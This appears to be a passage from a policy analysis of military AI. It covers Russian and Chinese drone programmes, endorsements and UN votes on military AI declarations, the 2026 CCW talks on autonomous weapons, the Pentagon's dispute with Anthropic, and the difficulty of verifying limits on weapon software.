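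Russia has reorganised its forces as well. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends its own units to the front. That December the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate branch called the Unmanned Systems Forces, and one of its officers said in November 2025 that it was operating. Ukraine had created a branch with the same name in 2024, so Russia was partly catching up. A separate branch can train crews and spread new tactics more quickly. It would also help Russia introduce autonomous drones, but its existence doesn't show that many are in use.

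Sanctions have done little to keep small computers out of Russian drones. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, yet its modules still arrive through intermediaries. The Department of Defense reports that China has continued to export microelectronics and small jet engines for Russian military drones. So Russia's speed depends partly on China, which could slow it down by restricting those exports.

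It is harder to smuggle in enough chips for a data centre. When Chervonenkis, built by the Russian technology company Yandex, became Russia's highest-ranked supercomputer in 2021, it had 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. DeepSeek and its parent later stockpiled about 30 times as many chips, of a newer generation. A shortage on this scale makes it very hard to train leading language models. It matters much less for drones, because software that recognises a truck takes far less computing power to train and runs on a module that fits in one hand. Russia can also download Chinese open-weight models for planning or cyber operations, so its lack of computing power limits it less than it did a few years ago.

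### How well China could use what it buys

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, argue that new equipment does not by itself make a military able to fight. They draw partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Japan, Taiwan, India and other countries who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. They conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble in wartime with targets it hadn't planned for. Finding and striking such targets quickly is one of the main things armies want from AI.

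Corruption could also spoil the equipment. Jones and colleagues mention defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. If officers falsify test results too, commanders will learn in combat that their software doesn't work. Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies focused too much on Chinese strengths, but they also say that the PLA has improved almost across the board.

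Chinese writers see some of the same problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many feared that the PLA was still behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They worried that it lacked good military data and that commanders might not be able to trust the systems. The articles predate recent language models, and officers who want funding have a reason to say they are behind. Still, their fear of American progress is much like the minister's fear of Chinese progress, and the two sides can't both be behind in the same area.

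DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports a more recent complaint by writers in the PLA's own newspaper, who cited Ukraine's digital battlefield system, Delta, to argue that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let frontline officers decide for themselves. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes China's study of the war in Ukraine as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China isn't fighting in it.

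These weaknesses don't necessarily make Chinese military AI less dangerous. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in software that advises commanders because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement. Such a military may rely more heavily on software, even when the software isn't ready. It could then adopt AI quickly but use it badly, which would give other countries more reason to worry about accidents and escalation than about falling behind.

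### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival's speed before, with expensive results. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

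In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now estimate that about four were in service at the time, fewer than America had.

Analysts had gone wrong largely by estimating what Soviet factories could build if the leadership gave missiles the highest priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Analysts could make a similar mistake today with procurement notices and televised drone swarms, which show what China wants and what it wants others to see. An error about AI may also take longer to correct, because satellites could find missile launchers, but a photograph of a drone doesn't show how good its software is.

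Forecasts of a rival's strength can also be too low. The Soviet Union went on to build missiles very quickly and overtook the United States in numbers around the end of the 1960s. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that, after one famous overestimate, US forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. A defence minister therefore can't simply discount every alarming report by a fixed amount, and needs to know what each one is based on.

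### Is developing AI more urgent?

Brekelmans said that Russian and Chinese speed makes it urgent to develop military AI. That depends on how far ahead or behind the rivals are, as well as on how fast they are moving. Suppose a country's capability is 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year, while its rival's is 50 and grows by 40 per cent. The rival catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(100/50)}{\ln(1.4/1.2)} \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

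If it takes five years to develop and field a response, the country is already late. But if the rival's capability is actually 30, perhaps because half of its equipment doesn't work as advertised, the rival needs about 7.8 years to catch up, and the country has nearly three years to spare. If the rival starts at 50 but grows by 30 per cent rather than 40, it needs 8.7 years. The numbers are made up, and nobody can measure military AI on a single scale like this, but the example shows that a modest error about a rival can make an emergency look like an ordinary planning problem, or the reverse.

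The minister's inference is fairly safe in Russia's case. Russian drones are already in combat, European armies might have to face them, and jamming gives much less protection against a drone that navigates by camera. Armies that have no other way to counter such drones should be looking for one now.

However, a country need not respond to a rival's weapon by building the same one. Interceptors, nets and guns can stop an autonomous drone whether or not the defender has autonomous drones. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to use deception, resilience and ways to hide from sensors in response to China's interest in sensing. Jones and colleagues recommend exploiting the PLA's command problems and building large numbers of cheap underwater vehicles. A rival's speed can therefore justify a lot of new spending, but to justify weaker human control, a government would need to show separately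 that keeping a person in charge of its own weapons would leave it unable to defend itself.

### Are rules more urgent too?

In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kmentt (2025) argues that autonomous weapons should be regulated before they are in wide use, because it will be harder to reverse course afterward. Kmentt heads the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument is plausible, since an army that has bought a weapon has also trained people to use it and written plans that depend on it, and the weapon's suppliers will lobby to keep selling it.

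In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army relied on them. But they banned chemical weapons, and most of them banned anti-personnel mines, after armies had used both on a huge scale. So a late agreement is possible, though many people may die before it comes.

Speed can also make it harder to agree on rules. A state that expects to be ahead in two years has little reason to accept a limit today, and negotiators may write rules for a technology that has changed by the time they finish. Kmentt acknowledges that mistrust makes many states reluctant to adopt rules their competitors might ignore. He replies that the advantage of weapons beyond human control is unclear at best, and that waiting for everyone guarantees a standstill. His point about waiting is strong, but his claim about military advantage is doubtful for drones that lose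 contact before an operator can pick a target.

As the technology moves faster, a good rule would become more valuable, but governments may be less likely to agree on it in time. Brekelmans is right about the urgency if he means that success would be more valuable. That doesn't mean a government should put more effort into every negotiation, since some have too little chance of producing anything.

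Probasco and colleagues, who have studied the Chinese evidence more closely than most, make the same two recommendations as the minister. They want the Pentagon to buy and test AI faster, and they want American officials to talk with China about the responsible use of software that advises commanders. They worry that such software might give a wrong picture of events during a crisis and push both sides towards escalation. They don't expect a binding agreement, but they think talks could lead to norms or minimum technical standards. This is good support for doing both, because faster buying helps an army keep up in a war and talks might prevent one from starting by mistake.

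The two can still conflict. If a ministry speeds up buying by cutting the tests that its diplomats recommend to other governments, those governments will notice. Hiebert reports that Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, warned of a "race to the bottom" after the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons. Barnes expected the effects to reach rival countries too, because rewarding the first supplier willing to drop a limit pressures everyone else to drop it.

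### Does talk of a race speed it up?

Critics of arms-race language could object that Brekelmans makes the problem worse by warning that rivals are moving fast. The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States, gives them some support. The Kennedy administration had good evidence by late 1961 that the gap didn't exist, but the United States still built up a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Fear of the gap was not the only cause, since the air force had wanted even more missiles and the programme predated Kennedy. But that fear had made a large force much easier to justify politically than a small one. Soviet leaders then had a real American lead to respond to.

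Something similar could happen between the United States and China. Officials in Washington cite PLA tenders when they call for faster procurement, Chinese officers cite American progress when they ask for the same, and each side uses the other's response as further evidence. As with the security dilemma, this can happen even if neither side wants a race.

The objection is weaker for Russia. Russian engineers put cameras and chips in drones because Ukrainian jamming was bringing the drones down, and they would have done so regardless of what a Dutch minister told Reuters. Staying quiet about a real threat also has a downside, because parliaments won't pay for defences against something nobody has described to them.

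A minister can reduce the harm by being specific. If a minister says "Russia is using drones that can pick their own targets, and we can't jam them," parliament knows what to buy and diplomats know what to regulate. They learn little from hearing that two very different countries are "moving very fast," and anyone who already wants to build more or test less can quote that claim in support.

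## Why the United States, China and others did not endorse the declaration

If governments don't accept limits because they fear faster rivals, their endorsements and votes should reflect that fear. The record since 2023 allows a fair check because the same governments have considered several similar texts, and some have changed their positions.

### Three summits

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
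|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 in an early count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No | No |

China endorsed the text at the first summit, in The Hague, but not the one at the second, in Seoul. The United States endorsed both, but not the third, in A Coruña. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia backed the Call to Action in The Hague, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Reuters reported China's endorsement at the time, in a story SCMP carried as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. In the Reuters report on A Coruña, Waldersee wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but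 including the United States", endorsed a text at the two earlier summits, but that is true only of Seoul.

The texts became more specific over those three years. In 2023 the participants mainly wanted to put responsible use "higher on the political agenda" (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). StratNews Global's *‘Blueprint’ For AI Use In Military Endorsed By 60 Countries* describes the Seoul text as more action-oriented. By 2026 the endorsing states were recommending audit trails, testing requirements in procurement and a named official in each government, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

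On nuclear weapons, however, Pathways to Action is less demanding than the Seoul document. The governments that backed the Seoul document agreed that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported, but Pathways to Action has no such provision. A nuclear power that could accept the Seoul text therefore had one less reason to object to Pathways to Action.

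In the same month as the 2023 summit in The Hague, the United States also presented its own Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, which contained ten measures. By November, 45 countries had joined it, including the Netherlands, Britain and South Korea but not China, SCMP reported. The United States was asking other countries to accept limits when Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and China was already America's main military rival.

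### Votes at the United Nations

In 2024, the United States voted for UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, the first Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. Klare's (2025) *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it voted against a similar one, resolution 80/58, a year later. The Assembly voted on that resolution and two related ones on 1 December 2025. The vote totals and most of the positions below come from the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

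| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

China appears to have abstained on resolution 80/23. The press release doesn't list abstentions, but China is not among the nine states that opposed the resolution, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained.

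Resolution 80/58 did little beyond setting up a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. Attending a meeting doesn't weaken an army, so fear of one-sided restraint can explain the American vote only if Washington was thinking of limits that might follow years later. It was, at least partly. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the delegation wrote that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over AI and over American forces. But the delegation complained about sovereignty and innovation, and didn't mention Russia, China or the risk that others would cheat.

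On 12 February 2026, a week after A Coruña, the United States also voted against a 40-member UN scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). A scientific panel places no restraints on any country, so a government that opposes one probably objects to the UN having any role in AI.

The nuclear vote shows how much the forum can matter. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Yet in Seoul a year earlier, France, Britain and the United States had accepted that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. They may have disliked other parts of 80/23, or they may accept a principle in a voluntary declaration that they won't accept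 as a demand from the Assembly. Neither explanation has much to do with a prisoner's dilemma.

The exchange that Washington had voted against took place in June 2026 and produced no consensus. China repeated there its support for human control and for a UN role. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times and called for a framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Universal participation is easy to call for because any large state can then block the framework by staying out.

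### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments came closest to a real limit in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which they banned blinding lasers. States in the CCW decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. An expert group has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2023 states told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group's chair was a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch. Kmentt explains that support was growing for banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating the rest.

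The group finished its report in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours cutting it down. The Washington Post reconstructed the session from documents and three people who knew what had happened. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report, lists the main deletions:

- a requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably"
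- a provision on taking ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike

The two delegations each brought around ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

These deletions are the best evidence of which game the great powers are playing, because two adversaries were negotiating the same text. Requiring human review of targets could create a real prisoner's dilemma. If the United States and Russia were in one, each would want the other to accept the requirement, and each would prefer that it apply to both rather than neither. We would expect them to argue about inspection, or to accept the wording and quietly ignore it. Instead they removed the requirement for everyone, which looks much more like deadlock, perhaps on both sides.

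The deletion of "predictably" and "reliably" is harder to explain by fear of an adversary, because an army gains from weapons that work predictably whatever the enemy does. A lawyer might still object to the words, because no system that learns from data is perfectly predictable and a strict reading could make useful weapons unlawful. The deletion therefore shows only that neither government wanted other states to hold it to that standard, not that either wants unreliable weapons.

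In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, put support for binding rules at 98 states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal in the closed meetings. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later just "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were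 removed by half past three.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Løvold plainly wanted a treaty and blames both powers, but his account is much more specific about Russia. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. The Americans helped weaken the text during the week, but it isn't clear whether they would have blocked the two o'clock version on their own.

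Refusing to negotiate is a strange choice for a government in a prisoner's dilemma. A protocol would not have bound Russia or the United States unless they chose to join, and during negotiations each could have demanded inspections or penalties strong enough to make joining worthwhile. A government could reasonably refuse if it were sure that nobody can inspect software well enough, because negotiations could then only produce a rule that only honest armies would keep, and it might fear public pressure to join such a treaty. Neither delegation seems to have given this reason.

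### What the three governments have said

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published an official reason for declining to endorse Pathways to Action, so their reasons have to be inferred from their other statements.

The American objection to UN control doesn't apply to A Coruña, because REAIM is not a UN body. In the same explanation of vote, the US delegation welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which is what REAIM offers. The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for military use of AI and pointed out that the Pentagon was the first military to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons. A government that believes its own rules are the best available may see no benefit in endorsing someone else's. Endorsing Pathways to Action would still have carried little risk, since it leaves so much to each state.

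American officials don't describe safety and military strength as conflicting either. They argued in their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that secure and robust AI would reduce unintentional harm in war by giving commanders a better picture of events. This is close to Brekelmans's claim that development and responsible use go hand in hand, but they concluded from it that the United States can ensure responsible use by itself.

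China sent Li Chijiang, a deputy head of its foreign ministry's arms control department, to A Coruña. According to the ministry's summary of his remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he supported human control, humanitarian law and the UN, and promised that China would not join an AI arms race. The summary doesn't explain why China didn't endorse the declaration. Li also urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", which delegates would have understood as a reference to the United States. That line goes back to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

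The fullest Chinese explanation comes from a journalist, Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, whose article Geopolitechs also summarises. Jin writes that China refused because the declaration is vague about "responsible use" and does nothing to offset the lead of countries that started early, and because China is catching up and needs room to develop its own systems. Jin also gives a reason that applies to both China and the United States. Rules on military AI are very hard to verify, and each side worries that the other will break them, which Jin calls "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

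Jin, writing from the other side of the rivalry, also uses the phrase "prisoner's dilemma", which gives Brekelmans some support. But Jin's other reasons don't fit that description. A country that refuses a limit because it is behind and wants to catch up would refuse even if its rival were certain to comply. That is a deadlock over that limit, at least until China has caught up. Jin also thinks the declaration is too weak to be worth signing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would constrain China.

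China's official statements are also hard to reconcile with its votes. It says the UN should lead, but it abstained on the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. When asked in March 2026 about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies, its defence ministry insisted that all relevant weapons must stay under human control (China Daily, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'*, 2026). China had not endorsed Pathways to Action a month earlier, although doing so would have made the same point.

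Russia has been more candid. Hiebert recounts that in a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said he understood that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes South Korea's East Asia Institute, which thinks Washington and Moscow ended up on the same side because the Trump administration distrusts international oversight of AI, while Russia distrusts rules that it sees as Western-led. On that reading, fear of each other isn't needed to explain why they deleted the same sentences.

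### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US domestic policy also aims to speed up military AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that, according to Hiebert, calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and for AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The following month the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to license them for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it was confident that such weapons wouldn't fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and made a deal with OpenAI the same day. Hours later, American forces were using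 Claude in operations against Iran, because it was built into the Maven targeting system. InternetUA, again citing the Post, reports that it helped identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day.

The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its wider powers to punish the supplier for them. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, found "ample support" for the designation and upheld it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was weighing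 its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This dispute does not prove that the administration rejects limits in principle. Anthropic's terms would have restricted only American forces, and a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse one-sided limits, as would a government in a stag hunt that doubted its rivals. The Pentagon also accepted some conditions. OpenAI's national security chief said that its models would run only in the cloud, which keeps them from being built directly into weapons. The severity of the Pentagon's response is stronger evidence that the administration rejects limits, because a customer worried only about capability could have bought from another company and taken no further action.

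The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons are better evidence. Its 2023 directive requires human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one. So in September American diplomats were deleting provisions from the UN text that resembled rules their own armed forces still had. They may have expected those rules to change soon, or they may have accepted the content but objected to other countries having a say in it. Either way, the American armed forces would have given up little by accepting wording so close to their existing policy, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gives up an advantage by showing restraint.

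### Why a state in a prisoner's dilemma might endorse anyway

The dilemma has a more basic problem as an explanation for the low number of endorsements in A Coruña. Endorsing a non-binding text is different from complying with it, so a government that intends to ignore the limits can still endorse the text.

Take the payoffs used earlier, where a government that refuses restraint gets 4 if its rival accepts limits and 2 if its rival refuses. Suppose that its endorsement makes the rival 5 percentage points more likely to show restraint, perhaps because the rival's parliament finds it reassuring. The government then gains 0.05 × (4 − 2) = 0.1 on average, while changing nothing about its own weapons. It should endorse unless the act of endorsing costs it more than 0.1. A dilemma therefore gives cynical governments a reason to endorse limits and break them. China's conduct in 2023 at least looks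 compatible with that, since it endorsed the Call to Action while its armed forces were requesting AI for a wide range of combat tasks. (The Call to Action was so general that the requests didn't break it.)

Endorsing the declaration constrains a government more if it expects to be held to its word. In a democracy, opposition politicians, courts and journalists can quote the text back at the defence ministry. Brekelmans's argument makes most sense for a non-binding declaration if it means that countries that keep their promises are wary of making promises that others won't keep. But that implies democracies would hold back while authoritarian governments signed freely. In A Coruña, most of the endorsers were democracies, including nearly all of western Europe, and Russia and China did not endorse. The United States was an exception, a democracy that held back as the argument predicts.

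The limits in Pathways to Action were probably too mild to hurt anybody, so the democracies lost nothing by endorsing them. That would reconcile their endorsement with the prediction, but it would also mean that there was no prisoner's dilemma over the declaration and that those who declined had some other reason.

### What changed in Washington

The United States endorsed limits in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, though it faced the same adversaries. Either the military situation or the American government's preferences could have changed. Both changes would alter the payoffs in a game, but they call for different remedies. If China's progress has made restraint more dangerous, inspections or a stronger alliance might persuade the United States to endorse limits again, but they won't help if the government simply dislikes international limits.

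The military situation did change, as Chinese AI models closed much of the gap with American ones and the war in Ukraine showed how much drones with AI guidance could do. A leader who feels a rival catching up has reason to be warier of rules. President Trump describes AI as a race for "global dominance", and Klare sees the votes of 2025 as consistent with that view.

However, American allies face the same rivals. Japan and South Korea are much closer to China than the United States is, and both endorsed Pathways to Action, as did Australia and Britain. If Chinese progress had made these limits too dangerous, at least some of those four would probably have backed out too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the United States has more of a lead to protect. But the timing also suggests a change of preferences. The United States supported military AI rules in September 2024 and again at the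 UN later that year, got a new president in January 2025, and opposed a similar UN resolution that November. It's hard to find a military development in those months that would have made a three-day meeting in Geneva dangerous.

The change of government is therefore the best explanation for the American refusal, though the evidence is circumstantial. It can't explain China's refusal, since Xi Jinping was in power throughout. China dropped out when the text became more specific and gained a passage on nuclear weapons, while American controls on chip exports were giving it more reason to distrust Western-led initiatives. Any of these could have been decisive, but the public record doesn't show which was.

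### The other countries that stayed away

Forty-five countries endorsed the A Coruña declaration, compared with 61 at Seoul. If the United States and China had both endorsed it, the total would still have been 47. Most of the fall came from smaller states, which have received much less commentary.

Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of transatlantic relations, had made some countries hesitant to join declarations. RSIS mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. A government that depends on American troops might well avoid a text that Washington had not endorsed. This could explain why Poland and the three Baltic states did not endorse it. The explanation fits Denmark badly, because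 Denmark endorsed the text despite having more at stake than any other country in the dispute over Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom.

Brekelmans told Reuters that governments were worried about adversaries, but if delegates described the mood correctly, these countries were worried about offending an ally. A Polish minister probably has both fears, but they lead to different policies. Better inspection of Russian weapons, for example, would not help a government that is waiting to learn the White House's position.

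Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that another reason was some governments' discomfort with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a document without legal force. This is plausible for states with small defence ministries, because keeping audit trails, assessing risks before deployment and appointing an official to coordinate it all takes much more work than agreeing that AI matters. A government might decline because it lacks the staff or hasn't yet worked out its own policy. Such a government needs training and money, and paragraph 24 of Pathways to Action recommends help of this kind for developing countries.

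Afina's explanation could also be a milder form of the minister's, since concrete limits are the ones that might put an army at a disadvantage. Poland may be an example. It was one of only seven countries, along with China, Iran and Türkiye, to abstain in the UN vote on autonomous weapons in December 2025. Poland borders Russia and is rearming quickly, so it may want to keep the option of using such weapons. Of the European states, it comes closest to behaving as Brekelmans described, though it might equally want that option whatever Russia did.

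### Why Ukraine endorsed

Ukraine endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), and then endorsed Pathways to Action on its first day. Because Pathways to Action has wide exceptions, endorsing it put Ukraine at almost no disadvantage on the battlefield.

Ukraine also had something to gain from endorsing the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, which all supply Ukraine with weapons, had endorsed it, and Ukraine benefits when it can show how its conduct in the war differs from Russia's. These motives are a guess, but they could explain Ukraine's endorsement even if it didn't expect Russia to reciprocate.

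Ukraine does not always vote with the majority. On the day of the AI votes in 2025, only Ukraine, Israel and the United States opposed a resolution on transparency in outer space, which 173 countries supported. Ukraine did not vote against or abstain on either the military AI or the autonomous weapons resolution.

Other countries with dangerous neighbours endorsed the mild limits in Pathways to Action without waiting for those neighbours to do the same. South Korea endorsed it although North Korea votes against even discussing the subject, and Pakistan endorsed it although India did not. Pakistan went further in November and pressed the CCW conference for a decision on autonomous weapons. A leader in AI may be reluctant to accept limits because it would lose some of its advantage, but a country with a weaker AI industry than its rival may think it would gain from limits that apply to both.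 The threat from a rival can then be a reason to want stronger limits.

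## Whether compliance could be checked and breaches answered

Limits that bind two rivals protect each of them only if it can find out when the other breaks them and can make the breach expensive. In the payoffs used earlier, a government that secretly breaks limits its rival keeps gets 4 rather than 3. If others catch it with probability p and then impose a penalty F, cheating stops paying when

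$$p \times F > 4 - 3 = 1$$

If other countries have only a one-in-four chance of catching a government that cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is the government's entire payoff from cheating. Brekelmans expected adversaries to break the rules and other countries to hold them to account, so his argument depends on a reasonable chance of detection as well as a serious penalty.

### The same drone before and after an update

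A technician may be able to turn a remotely piloted attack drone into an autonomous weapon between flights by changing a few lines of code, and the drone would look the same afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security write that a "smart" bomb, missile or car may likewise look just like a "dumb" one.

Inspectors who could examine the drones' software would need to check only a small sample. If 5 per cent of a large fleet carried banned software, a random sample of 45 would include at least one such drone about 90 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90. But once the inspectors left, the army could install the banned software on every drone, much faster than a country can build missiles or enrichment plants. CNAS calls inspection a weak solution until someone finds a way to prevent this.

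It mentions two possible remedies. A monitoring device could alert inspectors whenever the software changed, or the army could build the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Neither suits a war like the one in Ukraine, where armies keep updating their software. The device would send alerts constantly, and on the eve of a conflict a rival might mistake a routine repair for a breach. Drones whose code couldn't be updated would soon start missing their targets.

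Inspecting the code would give away secrets, just as sharing test data would. Cryptographers may eventually find a way to prove that a program has some property, such as waiting for confirmation, without revealing the rest of it. An inspector would still need to know that the drone was running the same program.

### What other evidence would miss

Inspectors could look at other things besides code.

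| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | That an army tested one version under certain conditions | Later versions, and failed tests the army left out |
| Weapon logs | Whether an operator approved each target | False entries, and drones that keep no log |
| Large computing sites | That a country is training very large models | Small models for drones, and models downloaded from elsewhere |
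| Incident reports | Faults the owner admits | Accidents nobody else noticed |
| Size, range and numbers | How much damage a force could do | Who or what chooses the targets |
| Behaviour in the open | How, say, an uncrewed ship approaches other vessels | Anything out of sight, or kept back for wartime |

The most important thing to check is whether a person chose the target, and logs come closest to showing this. An army can make its logs hard to falsify afterwards. Each time an operator approves a target, the control station writes an entry and computes a short digital fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. The army sends only the fingerprints to a neutral body. If someone later questions a strike, the army hands over the entry, and the neutral body recomputes the fingerprint. If anyone has altered the entry, the new fingerprint won't match the one the army sent earlier.

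This method would prove that nobody had rewritten the record, but not that the record was true to begin with, since software could log an approval that no person gave. It would work best for an army that wants to demonstrate its good conduct, and would do little to catch one that planned to cheat from the start.

Computing sites are easier to find because they are large and use a lot of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with inventories of chips. This might give warning of a powerful new model for cyber operations or planning, but it would miss the software in an attack drone.

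Negotiators could also avoid the software problem by regulating weapons' visible features. CNAS gives the example of prohibiting all small armed drones, however intelligent, if the worry is swarms that hunt people. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, since it was harder to verify which missiles carried nuclear warheads. But bans that are easier to check also prohibit a larger number of useful weapons. Ukraine could not accept a ban on small armed drones, because they carry out most of its strikes.

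### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking compliance required inspectors on site, who could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures derived by technical experts.

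They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground until around 1990.

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. If better analysis lets inspectors learn more from a given log, they catch more cheating but also pick up more secrets. The inspected country then wants to hand over less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more inspections. He is writing about large training runs, where at least the buildings are visible. The problem is worse for drones, because the difference between a drone that complies and one that doesn't can be hidden on a memory card.

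He also warns that verification can't create an interest in restraint where none exists, which may be the case in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### Why some limits lasted

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned weapons to modern nuclear treaties. They attribute the results to how much states want a limit and whether it can work in practice. How much they want one depends mainly on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether others can see that they do, and how many countries have to take part.

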